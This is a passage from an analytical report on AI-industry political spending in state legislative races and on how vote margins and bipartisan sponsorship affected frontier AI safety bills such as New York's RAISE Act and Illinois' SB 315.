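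A little-known state legislator could count on much less backlash. Few voters follow state legislative races, so many would see the attack without learning who paid for it. A local newspaper might name the donors, but in the Missouri experiment a news article of that kind made no apparent difference. A plain list of donors and amounts did, which suggests that the legislator should mail one to likely primary voters as soon as the attacks begin. He would need the money for that mailing in advance. A legislator deciding whether to introduce a bill should assume that an attack will lose him votes.

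## What it costs to influence a state legislative race

Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores. At $250,000 a seat, the same money would pay for attacks on 32 state legislators, enough to make up a majority of the New York State Senate. So if $250,000 is realistic, a group that can afford one contested congressional primary can threaten a large part of a legislature. The figure looks about right for Illinois, but it is much too low for a contested seat in California and probably too high for the smallest states.

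### Prices in five states

In the March 2026 Illinois primaries, a committee funded by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel spent more than $2.5 million on ten legislative races around Chicago, or about $250,000 each, according to Illinois Public Media's *Super PAC scorecard*. Making Our Tomorrow, a committee that Meta set up to support Democrats, spent about $750,000 on four races, or about $187,500 each.

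California's contested seats cost far more, partly because its districts are so large. An Assembly member represents about 494,000 people and a state senator about 988,000, more than a member of Congress does. In under two months, interest groups spent $9.2 million on the primary in Assembly District 67, near Los Angeles, which is more than the campaign against Bores cost. They attacked the labor leader Ada Briceño and promoted her rival Mark Pulido. Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026), an article by Kate Wolffe of the news site CalMatters, reports that most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the crypto executive Chris Larsen.

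That race was exceptional, but several others also drew millions of dollars. California Political Review's *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) reports that the most expensive legislative contest of the general election had drawn $5.6 million from both sides between June and mid-October. California races were also expensive before the AI groups began spending. Los Angeles Times' *These special interests are spending big to influence which Democrats win* (2024) found that outside groups had spent more than $20 million on four Los Angeles races that year, an average of more than $5 million each.

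In Texas, Meta's Republican committee, Forge the Future Project, spent much smaller amounts before the March 2026 primary. Waltens, writing for the conservative outlet Texas Scorecard, lists three State Senate candidates who received between $152,000 and $194,000 in support, and eight House members who received between $9,000 and $38,000. A company can do a legislator a favor for sums this small, but these figures don't measure the cost of defeating one.

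One way to estimate the cost of influencing a state legislative race is to scale Leading the Future's spending against Bores in his congressional race by population. New York's congressional districts average about 777,000 residents, and its State Assembly districts average about 135,000. At the same spending per resident, an Assembly race would cost about $1.4 million. A Vermont House race, with about 4,300 residents per member, would cost about $44,000. A California Assembly race would cost $5.1 million, which is close to what the most expensive contests there actually cost.

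| Chamber | Votes for a majority | Price per seat | Basis for the price | Seats $8 million would reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Assembly | 41 of 80 | $5.1 million | Bores race, per resident | 1 |
| New York Assembly | 76 of 150 | $1.4 million | Bores race, per resident | 5 |
| Illinois House | 60 of 118 | $187,500 to $250,000 | Meta's and the betting companies' averages | 32 to 42 |
| Texas Senate | 16 of 31 | $194,000 | Meta's largest support for a Senate candidate | all 31 |
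| Texas House | 76 of 150 | $38,000 | Meta's largest support for a House member | all 150 |
| Vermont House | 76 of 150 | $44,000 | Bores race, per resident | all 150 |

The Texas rows overstate an opponent's reach, for the reason given above. The New York estimate could be too high, because an attack on an obscure legislator has less to compete with than one in a crowded Manhattan race for Congress. It could also be too low, because the cost of hiring consultants and making advertisements doesn't fall in proportion to the size of the district.

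These prices determine how much protection a larger majority gives. In a chamber of 150, an opponent must turn 5 members to deny a coalition of 80 its majority, and 35 to do the same to a coalition of 110. With $8 million, it can spend $1.6 million attacking each of the 5, but only about $229,000 attacking each of the 35. At the New York price, attacking 5 members would cost about $7 million, just within that budget. Attacking 35 would cost about $49 million, more than twice what Leading the Future had in the bank after the elections.

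In Vermont the same 35 attacks would cost about $1.5 million, so even a large margin there can't exhaust a rich opponent's budget. All these sums are for an opponent who pays for every attack. If fear spreads from one target to others, as in the models of random and ordered targeting, the opponent can spend less.

### Whether the advertising would work

Money should change more votes in a state legislative race than in a high-profile one. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw studied elections from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer, partly by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, where voters saw different amounts of advertising. Advertising had an effect at every level, but a much larger one in races for lower offices than in presidential elections. It worked mainly by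 persuading voters, not by getting more of a candidate's supporters to vote.

The study didn't cover state legislators, who are usually even less well known than treasurers. Television is also an inefficient way to reach their voters. A New York City station broadcasts to dozens of Assembly districts at once, so an attacker would pay to reach many people who can't vote in the race. Meta's Texas committee instead bought digital advertisements, mail and phone calls.

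Kalla and Broockman (2018) are much more pessimistic about campaign contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of contact's average effect on candidate choice in general elections is zero. Some early contact persuaded people, but the effect faded before election day. Contact also worked in a few cases where a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters.

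Their finding is less reassuring for primaries, where they did see persuasive effects. In a general election most voters choose their party's candidate, but in a primary they can't decide by party. The same is true of many general elections in California, where the top-two primary can leave voters choosing between two Democrats. Most of the tech-funded spending there in 2026 went into contests between Democrats.

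Voters also know very little about what state legislators do, and most can't name their own. Rogers (2017), in *Electoral Accountability for State Legislative Roll Calls and Ideological Representation*, examined 30 votes in 11 states and found that voters had rewarded or punished legislators for only four of those votes. A vote for an AI safety law is therefore unlikely to hurt a legislator by itself. It's equally unlikely to have earned the legislator much loyalty, so an attacker can campaign on another subject without having to overcome voters' gratitude for the law.

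The effect of an attack also depends on how close the race already was. Suppose a tenth of the residents of a New York Assembly district vote in the Democratic primary, about 13,500 people. An incumbent who would have won 52 to 48 loses if 271 of his voters switch to the challenger. If he would have won 60 to 40, the attacker has to win over 1,351 voters, and a $250,000 campaign would have to do it for an average of $185 or less each. Halving the turnout would halve the number of voters the campaign has to win over, which is one reason low-turnout primaries attract rich groups.

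### Where the AI industry spent in 2026

Meta announced the largest program for state elections, with $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a California committee. It eventually had four committees, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. In July and August 2026, the larger committee refunded $22 million to Meta and the California committee refunded $3 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them. They left at most $40 million of the $65 million.

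Jenkins (2025), in *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*, reported that Leading the Future would also run state committees alongside its federal ones, starting in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio. In a February 2026 statement to Fox News, its strategists promised "sustained engagement at both the state and federal levels" (*AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries*, 2026). Its clearest spending on a state office, however, was in support of Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The large sums it is known to have spent in New York and Illinois went into congressional primaries.

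In California, tech companies and investors spent at least $50 million on legislative races, and at least nine Democrats they supported won. Almost all of that money came through three committees. Grow California, funded mainly by Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Meta's own California committee spent $2.6 million on five Democrats, at least three of whom won. Most of that $2.6 million went to Scott Sakakihara, a former Palantir executive.

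Only Meta's committee openly says that it wants legislators who are receptive to "AI innovation", and its $2.6 million is about 5 percent of the total. The other two groups stress that they aren't advocating for any particular issue, according to Wolffe's article. California Leads is still relevant because Google and Meta have an interest in AI law, but it would be misleading to count every dollar as spending against AI regulation.

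Larsen's position on AI is the hardest to identify. He had spent heavily in support of Bores, and in October he said California should stop building data centers until it has more AI rules. Yet Grow California spent heavily against Jackie Elward, an Assembly candidate who wanted moratoriums on "anything related to AI". Larsen describes the group as a response to the power of labor unions, and their support for Elward explains the spending better than AI policy does.

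The industry's results elsewhere were weaker or harder to interpret. In Illinois, one of the four candidates Meta supported, Paul Kendrick, won. The betting companies had also supported the three who lost, including Jamie Andrade, a sitting representative. Seven of the ten candidates the betting companies supported won, but four of those winners already held seats in the legislature.

Meta's Texas committee spent over $1.2 million, including about $495,000 on a candidate for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. The House members it supported were incumbents, and nearly every legislative incumbent in the state was on course to win on election day, according to the Texas Tribune's *Incumbents prevail in Texas legislative races amid proxy battles* (2026). Their victories are therefore weak evidence that Meta's money made a difference. Meta may still have gained goodwill. It has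 data centers in Texas, and the Tribune expects data center regulation to be a major issue when the legislature meets in 2027.

Most of the reported spending supported allies or backed one newcomer over another. The main candidates whom the California groups opposed, or whose rivals they promoted, were Briceño, Elward, the environmental advocate Sarah Rascón and the Santa Ana council member Jessie Lopez. None was a sitting legislator whom the groups could punish for an AI bill. Doug Fiefia, who did have an AI bill in Utah, won his State Senate race.

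Supporting newcomers may suit the industry better than punishing sponsors. It doesn't draw attention to a popular law, and a friendly legislator in a safe seat can stay for years. Nine members can't control California's 120-member legislature, but they can eliminate a narrow margin, especially if some of them sit on the committees that hear AI bills. Eight of the nine are new, so it's unknown how they'll vote. KALW's *Tech money proves effective in state elections* (2026) reports that some have promised to impose guardrails on AI, although their records and alliances are more favorable to the industry.

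### What the public filings leave out

Nobody has a complete count of AI spending on state legislators. Citation Needed's tracker covers independent expenditures that super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission, so it omits committees that spend only on state races. Researchers have to compile that spending from separate state filings. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the Tech Oversight Project had counted over $20 million of AI money in state-level races by August 2026, most of it from Meta and Google. The same article puts AI groups' federal spending at $55.5 million. The state figure is rough because it depends on a judgment about whether groups like California Leads count as AI money.

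Meta's largest committee is particularly hard to track. It can operate in several states, and Freeman (2026) reports in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* that tax forms revealed its $45 million. At that time Meta hadn't said which states it would target. The committee had spent only about $329,000 by the end of 2025, mostly on polling, consultants and lawyers. A legislator in any state with an AI bill could reasonably have feared that much of the $45 million was meant for races like his, and would have learned of the refunds only months later.

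### Why a cheap race isn't always a cheap threat

An attacker needs a rival candidate to unseat a legislator. If nobody files to run against him, $250,000 of advertising can embarrass him but not remove him. A threat made after the filing deadline can't be carried out until the next election, usually two or four years later. Most incumbents also start well ahead, and fewer than one in twenty incumbents lost their primaries in 2022.

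An opponent can attack many more legislators than it can expect to defeat. If $8 million paid for 32 attacks and each raised the target's chance of losing by 10 percentage points, a generous assumption for safe incumbents, the spending would cause about three extra defeats, which would reverse few majorities. The other 29 legislators would still have gone through an unpleasant campaign and might want to avoid another.

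States can cap direct contributions to candidates but not independent spending, so contribution limits don't protect a legislator from outside groups and mainly make it harder for the target to reply. In 2020 California allowed contributions of up to $4,700 per election, according to KQED's *Brace for the Deluge* (2020). At that limit, a candidate would need 54 donors giving the maximum to match a $250,000 attack, and nearly 2,000 to match the $9.2 million spent in Briceño's race. Her allies had to respond with their own independent spending.

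Strong local support can make up for a lack of money. Elward, a city council member in Rohnert Park with union support, won Assembly District 12 even though Grow California spent nearly $4 million backing her Democratic opponent, Eric Lucan, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). The political scientist David McCuan told CalMatters that early, uncoordinated spending by several groups made Elward better known, and that voters held the tech money against Lucan even though he had disowned it. Targets of such spending hope for this kind of backlash, but Elward was one of very few exceptions that year, and legislative races rarely become known for their outside money.

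Briceño had the state Democratic Party's endorsement, and her own polls had her well ahead of Pulido in April. She says the money against her was "absolutely" the reason he got past the primary. Losing candidates often make such claims, and nobody outside her campaign has confirmed those polls. But outside money was about 18 to 1 against her, even counting the $500,000 that two card rooms spent supporting her. In Rascón's State Senate race, her allies spent $450,000, against $9 million in support of the winner, Sara Hernandez. Bores, by contrast, lost with more AI money on his side than against him.

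Unions are the most likely source of substantial spending to defend a candidate in a state race. By mid-October, they had spent $1.4 million helping Lopez in the Santa Ana contest, compared with $2.7 million from the two largest tech-funded groups. But unions choose candidates mainly for their views on labor, so they may not defend a business-friendly Democrat or a Republican just for supporting an AI safety bill. AI safety groups' state funds have been small. Encode AI's California committee had about $120,000 in September 2025, less than half the cost of one Illinois race.

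A defense fund for state legislators could be modest in some states. Five million dollars would match twenty attacks at the Illinois price, or more than a hundred at the Vermont estimate, but in California it could run out in a single district.

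## Vote margins and bipartisan sponsors on AI bills

Most of the main bills on frontier AI (the most powerful models) passed with dozens of votes to spare. Their history suggests how a large margin affects a law and the legislators who vote for it.

The table also includes the US Senate's 1 July 2025 vote on a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium, part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, would have used federal broadband money to discourage states from regulating AI. The last column shows the minimum possible number of Republican yes votes, assuming every Democrat in the chamber voted yes.

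| Bill and chamber | Vote | Votes needed | Margin | Republicans in favor, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, New York Senate, June 2025 | 58–1 | 32 | 26 | 17 |
| RAISE Act, New York Assembly, June 2025 | 119–22 | 76 | 43 | 16 |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate, May 2026 | 52–5 | 30 | 22 | 12 |
| SB 315, Illinois House, May 2026 | 110–0 | 60 | 50 | 32 |
| Removal of the moratorium, US Senate, July 2025 | 99–1 | 51 | 48 | 52 |

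California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, had less support. In August 2024 it passed the State Assembly with seven or eight votes more than the 41 it needed. Democrats held 62 of the 80 Assembly seats, so at least a dozen of them voted no or didn't vote. The bill had about nine votes to spare in the State Senate. Its milder successor, SB 53, won the votes of nearly three-quarters of each house in September 2025.

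### Whether the votes cost anything

A vote of 58–1 was fairly normal in the New York Senate. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the official transcript for 12 June 2025, shows that 15 of the 23 bills just before the RAISE Act on one of that day's lists had at most one vote against. Several of the 15 were minor, such as a tax exemption for a fire district or a pension application by one public employee's widower. The Senate handled the RAISE Act in the same way. The secretary read its last section, the senators voted, and its sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, explained his vote.

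They also had little time to study it. The final text appeared on 9 June, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. Three days later, the Senate's Rules Committee approved it 20–0 and both houses passed it.

But senators objected to other bills that day, including ones about AI. Nine voted against a bill on discrimination by AI systems, including the Republican George Borrello, a cosponsor of the RAISE Act. Senator Walczyk, also a Republican, questioned Gounardes at length about a bill on labeling AI-generated media, including whether it would discourage AI companies from coming to New York. A bill to end free gas connections passed 34–25, with two more votes than it needed. So the near-unanimous vote on the RAISE Act probably reflects wide acceptance of it, though it doesn't show how hard senators would have fought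 for it.

Cosponsorship is a somewhat better guide to commitment, because a member has to choose to sign on. PRIA lists 16 Senate cosponsors, which makes 17 senators with Gounardes. That is 29 percent of those who voted yes and 15 short of a majority. Cosponsoring a popular bill is also fairly easy, so even 17 may overstate the number of committed senators.

None of these New York legislators was defying an AI super PAC, because Leading the Future launched two months after the vote. The Illinois legislators voted after the group had begun spending, but Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported their bill, SB 315. This unusual support from two of the best-known companies the bill regulates meant that legislators risked little by voting for it. The 110–0 vote is therefore almost no evidence of how Illinois legislators would behave if the industry opposed a bill.

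Large margins are common for other AI bills too. O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) lists the votes on a New York bill about AI in news as 131–1 in the Assembly and 53–7 in the Senate. The RAISE Act had many more opponents in the Assembly, with 22.

The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws overstates support for removing it even more. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. In the preceding days, the outcome had depended on a few Republican votes and was much closer than the final count. The vote also didn't end the effort to block state AI laws, as it would have if 99 senators had been firmly opposed. The White House and its allies in Congress tried again within months, and in December 2025 Trump signed an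 executive order directed against state AI laws.

### What the RAISE Act's margin protected

The RAISE Act passed with 58 votes in the Senate and 119 in the Assembly, more than the two-thirds majorities (42 and 100) needed to override a veto. Governor Kathy Hochul still insisted on a rewrite.

New York's procedure gave Hochul time to bargain. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* explains that a governor can negotiate specific changes in exchange for a signature, and that a sponsor whose bill passed the Senate first can ask for it to be held back from the governor. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June but delivered it to Hochul only on 9 December. She signed it ten days later, and Gounardes himself introduced the agreed replacement on 8 January, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) records.

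The table compares the text that the legislature passed, as PRIA summarises it, with the replacement published by the New York State Senate.

| | As passed in June 2025 | Replacement agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Safeguards required before release | No such rule, but developers must follow their own published plan |
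| Harm covered | 100 or more people, or about $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The most important loss, shown in the second row, is the requirement to hold back unreasonably risky models, which AI Safety Newsletter's *The RAISE Act* counted among the bill's four main requirements. Under the replacement, the attorney general can punish a large developer for breaking its own safety plan, making false statements or failing to publish and report what the law requires, but releasing a dangerous model isn't a violation in itself. The maximum penalties also fell by 90 percent, and the duties begin more than nine months later than they otherwise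 would have.

The replacement is stronger in a few ways. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also file a statement with the new oversight office and help pay its costs. The law now covers disasters that harm as few as 51 people.

The large vote may have produced some of these gains or discouraged Hochul from vetoing the bill outright. California offers a rough comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had too few votes in the Assembly for an override, while Hochul negotiated over a bill that had more than enough in both houses. But the governors had different views and faced different bills, and Hochul could ask for something close to California's SB 53, which didn't exist when Newsom decided. California's legislature also hasn't overridden a veto in more than four decades, so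 Newsom had little reason to worry about the exact count.

The legislature's later vote is better evidence that the margin gave limited protection. After passing the stricter bill, almost unanimously in the Senate, the legislature passed the weaker one. Most members apparently preferred a weaker law to a fight with the governor. To protect a clause such as the one on unsafe models, sponsors needed enough members who would override her veto to keep it. Fifty-eight senators voted for the whole bill, but that doesn't show that even the 42 needed for an override would have voted for one over a single clause.

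The AI discrimination bill's wide margin helped it even less. The Senate passed it 50–9, with 18 votes more than it needed, on the same day as the RAISE Act. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* reports that the bill then went to the Assembly's Rules Committee and never reached a floor vote.

### Whether anyone was punished for a vote

Of the 177 legislators who voted for the RAISE Act, published accounts of Leading the Future's spending name only Alex Bores as a target. Micah Lasher, the rival whom the group left alone, both voted for the bill and cosponsored it. An early version of the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists him first among 17 cosponsors.

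Every seat in the New York legislature was up for election in 2026, so the group had many chances to punish legislators who had only voted for the bill. It doesn't seem to have done so, although state records are incomplete and may miss some smaller spending. Gounardes led the bill in the Senate, but he isn't among the reported targets either. Unlike Bores, he wasn't running for Congress.

Illinois provides little evidence yet on whether large majorities protect legislators from AI industry election spending, because its legislators voted on SB 315 in May 2026, two months after their primaries. Opponents who wanted to punish them in a primary would have to wait until 2028.

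Legislators who only vote for AI bills have had little to fear so far, though probably not because of the size of the majority. A bill with 80 supporters in the Assembly would still have left Leading the Future with the same two lead sponsors to choose from.

### The case for sponsors from both parties

Some advocates hope to protect a bill by having both Democrats and Republicans sponsor it. Leading the Future needs votes from both parties to pass its national framework in Congress, so attacking a Democrat over a bill that Republicans also sponsored may offend Republicans whose help it wants later. A joint bill is also harder to present as one party's project and more likely to survive a change in control of the legislature.

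This argument works best against an opponent who campaigns openly against the bill. But most of the advertising against Bores was about his work at Palantir, so Republicans who had supported the RAISE Act had little reason to feel attacked. The advertisements also ran in a Democratic primary, where a Republican colleague's praise won't do much for a Manhattan candidate and might lose him votes.

Leading the Future also has a separate arm for each party's races. If a bill has one lead sponsor from each party, the group can attack either one with messages meant to turn primary voters in that party against the sponsor. It can also choose to attack whichever sponsor is weaker.

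The RAISE Act is a reasonable test because it had Republican cosponsors. In the Senate they were Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. The longer list of Assembly cosponsors in FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* includes Republicans Keith Brown and Michael Tannousis. Their support didn't keep Leading the Future from attacking Bores. But both lead sponsors were Democrats, and the group might have been more careful if a prominent Republican had shared the credit equally. No similar attack on a bill with lead sponsors from both parties is known, so that possibility is largely untested.

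Support from both parties did matter when Congress voted on the moratorium. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so the 47 Democrats needed at least four Republicans to reach 51 votes. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, offered the amendment to remove the moratorium. Days earlier, Blackburn had agreed with Cruz on a shorter moratorium with exceptions for laws such as those protecting children online, but she changed her mind and the compromise failed. Her decision helped opponents of the moratorium far more than most of the votes they gained once the result was clear.

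### Republican sponsors under pressure

The Trump administration targeted Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill early in its campaign against state AI rules, according to Axios. Fiefia, a Utah Republican, publicly defied the White House for months, criticised AI money during his State Senate campaign, and won his June primary. He says he will keep working on AI policy in the State Senate.

Fiefia's win is encouraging for Republicans because Trump's opposition has been so dangerous in primaries. It shows that a Republican can openly resist the White House on AI and still advance, at least in Utah. It also suggests that criticizing AI money can help Republicans as well as Democrats. But the White House wanted to stop a bill, and Fiefia's win doesn't mean his colleagues will feel free to vote for the next one.

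Unlike Bores, Fiefia isn't known to have faced spending by Leading the Future, so his race doesn't show whether a Republican sponsor could survive several million dollars of advertising. On the same day, another Utah Republican who ran on an AI issue, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee, lost her primary challenge to Representative Blake Moore. She had campaigned on Moore's decision not to directly oppose a huge proposed data center. Her defeat is weak evidence about the politics of AI safety rules, because challengers to sitting members of Congress usually lose and a data center is a separate issue.

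In Texas, the Republican Giovanni Capriglione dropped most of his AI bill to keep it alive. His first version, filed in December 2024, would have placed broad duties on companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people. After strong objections from business, he introduced a much narrower bill in March 2025 that concentrated on government use of AI and on certain intentional abuses. It passed almost unanimously. Leading the Future didn't exist yet, so ordinary lobbying was enough to get the bill narrowed. Much of the opposition ended when the provisions it objected to were removed, so the margin alone is a poor way to judge the bill.

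### What the other party's votes cost

In New York and Illinois, Democrats could have passed these bills alone. The RAISE Act needed 32 votes in the New York Senate, where Democrats held 41 seats, and 76 in the Assembly, where they held 103. In Illinois, they held 40 Senate seats and needed 30 votes, and held 78 House seats and needed 60. Sponsors in such states have little reason to weaken a bill to attract Republicans. New York Democrats needed only one Republican senator for a two-thirds majority in both houses, provided every Democrat was willing to override a Democratic governor. The large concessions on the RAISE Act went to that governor, and more Republican votes would not have prevented them.

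Whether a concession is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the bill's chances. Suppose a bill has a 70 percent chance of becoming law and staying in force, and winning the other party's support would remove a fifth of its value. The concession makes sense only if it raises the chance above 87.5 percent, because 0.8 times 87.5 is 70. That is a large increase to expect where one party already has the votes to pass the bill. In Congress, or in a state such as Utah where Republicans control the legislature, a Democratic bill may have almost no chance without Republican support, so a much larger concession can make sense.

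Weakening a bill can also lead to weaker laws in other states. In Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*, Bores says that he and Gounardes dropped a section on independent audits from the RAISE Act after it had been "weakened". Legislators elsewhere had worried that the weakened section would set the upper limit for later audit laws. Hochul's use of SB 53 as a model suggests that they were right to worry that concessions in one state would spread to others.

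Illinois later adopted an audit requirement in SB 315. Digital Policy Alert reports that the bill passed the state Senate after four floor amendments, and *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the House followed on 27 May. The audit duty begins in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The stricter Illinois rule passed with Republican votes, though the support of OpenAI and Anthropic must have made those votes much easier to get.

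The legislators who advised Bores belonged to a private chat group that he founded for people working on frontier AI bills. Its nine members, from seven states, shared bill language and compared what lobbyists were telling them. Monique Priestley, a state representative from Vermont, said the group made her feel less intimidated about taking on bills that attract intense lobbying, since often only one or two people in a legislature are trying to lead. None of the members was a Republican. Including Republican sponsors like Fiefia would not require weakening the bills, and they probably need the group's support more than they need another yes vote.

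## Whether AI lawmaking slowed after the spending threats

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and named Alex Bores as a target that November. Most state legislatures had finished their 2025 sessions by then, so 2026 was the first year in which many legislators considered AI bills knowing of the spending threat. If the threat frightened them, the 2026 sessions should have produced fewer bills, weaker bills or fewer sponsors. But President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, so either the order or the threat could have caused a decline in lawmaking.

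### Counts of AI bills and laws

The number of AI-related state bills doesn't seem to have fallen. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561 by March.

MultiState, a government affairs firm, defines "AI-related" very broadly, including bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition and study committees, as well as "right to compute" bills, which the industry tends to like. Some of the 1,561 bills may also date from 2025, because 23 of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026 let unfinished bills carry over. JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) gives the same warning about the 300 bills it was tracking on 1 February.

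Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that a second tracker, kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures, listed over 800 bills by 20 March 2026, compared with over 1,000 in all of 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only 210 bills in 2025 because it left out those unlikely to affect private companies that develop or use AI. A 2025 total from one tracker therefore can't be compared with a 2026 total from another.

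States had enacted 121 AI laws by 1 July 2025 and 109 by 1 July 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) by Brennen, director of the Center on Technology Policy at New York University. This 10 percent drop could easily be chance. The number of states with a new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29.

| Measure | Counted by | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
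| AI-related bills, broadly defined | MultiState | 1,208 in the full year | 1,561 by March |
| AI laws enacted by 1 July | Brennen | 121 | 109 |
| States with a new AI law by 1 July | Brennen | 39 | 29 |
| Data center laws enacted by 1 July | Brennen | 27 | 28 |

Legislative calendars explain part of the fall in the number of states. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they could account for up to four states of the ten-state fall. Ten of the states without a new AI law were also still in session on 1 July, including California, whose legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

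Brennen thinks federal efforts to block state laws may have reduced the number of states acting, but doesn't mention super PACs. He found no obvious pattern in which states held back. About 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control.

### Too few frontier bills to measure a decline

Most of these bills are unrelated to the kind of law that made Bores a target. Frontier or foundation model bills made up 2.9 percent of the bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's chart of categories for 2025, which is six or seven bills. For 2026, Brennen says only that "a handful" of states introduced bills like the California and New York laws.

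The yearly counts are too small to show even a large effect. If seven frontier bills a year is normal, chance alone would produce three or fewer in about one year out of twelve. If an industry threat halved the number of bills, no one could tell the drop from an ordinary quiet year by the count alone.

States have enacted even fewer laws. California and New York passed frontier safety laws in 2025, and Illinois did in 2026. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections for frontier developers from the same legislative model, leaving out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. Massachusetts legislators were still considering a bill in July.

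### What Illinois and California passed

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law closely follows those of California and New York but adds a yearly audit by an independent firm, which no other state requires, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Large developers must publish a redacted summary of each audit and give the full report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

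The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. In WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, says a company could follow its plan fully and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge the models themselves.

Legislators also softened the bill before passing it. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that they moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens can't sue under the law. But they kept the audits over the objections of TechNet, a technology industry group, which complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

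State Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored a bill stricter than New York's final law after Leading the Future had begun its campaign against Bores. Their state was one of the four where the group had said it would start. Their sponsorship is evidence that the campaign did not deter every legislator.

The Illinois bill is weaker evidence about whether the spending threats slowed lawmaking because OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by "advancing aligned frameworks". A company that already has to obey two similar laws loses little by accepting a third, and it benefits if other states copy the same text instead of writing their own. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, complains in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the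 shared template may suit the largest developers but worries everyone else. OpenAI's president was among Leading the Future's founding donors, so the Illinois sponsors could reasonably guess that the group wouldn't punish them for a bill OpenAI had endorsed.

California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, regulate AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry and, from 2029, bars anyone who isn't on it from auditing AI systems for compliance with state law. SB 813 sets criteria for "independent verification organizations", a voluntary higher tier of auditors. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them as a California-only standard, according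 to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Senator Jerry McNerney and Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the two California bills in early 2025, before Leading the Future existed. The bills are evidence that these two legislators persisted under the threat, but they are not evidence of whether others decided against introducing bills.

Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of stationing verification organizations inside frontier AI companies and of a government-verified "kill switch". A governor worried about industry money would be unlikely to raise these ideas unprompted, though Newsom was in his last months in office.

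### Bills that died or shrank

A Utah House committee unanimously approved Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill in 2026. The Trump administration then wrote to the State Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it quickly died, according to AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). Daniel McCay, the Republican state senator whose seat Fiefia later won, was glad the bill died and told AP that its whistleblower and risk disclosure rules would have driven AI companies out of Utah.

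AP also says AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri failed because the Trump administration resisted them. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis wanted a bill with parental controls on children's use of AI. It passed the State Senate easily but failed in the House.

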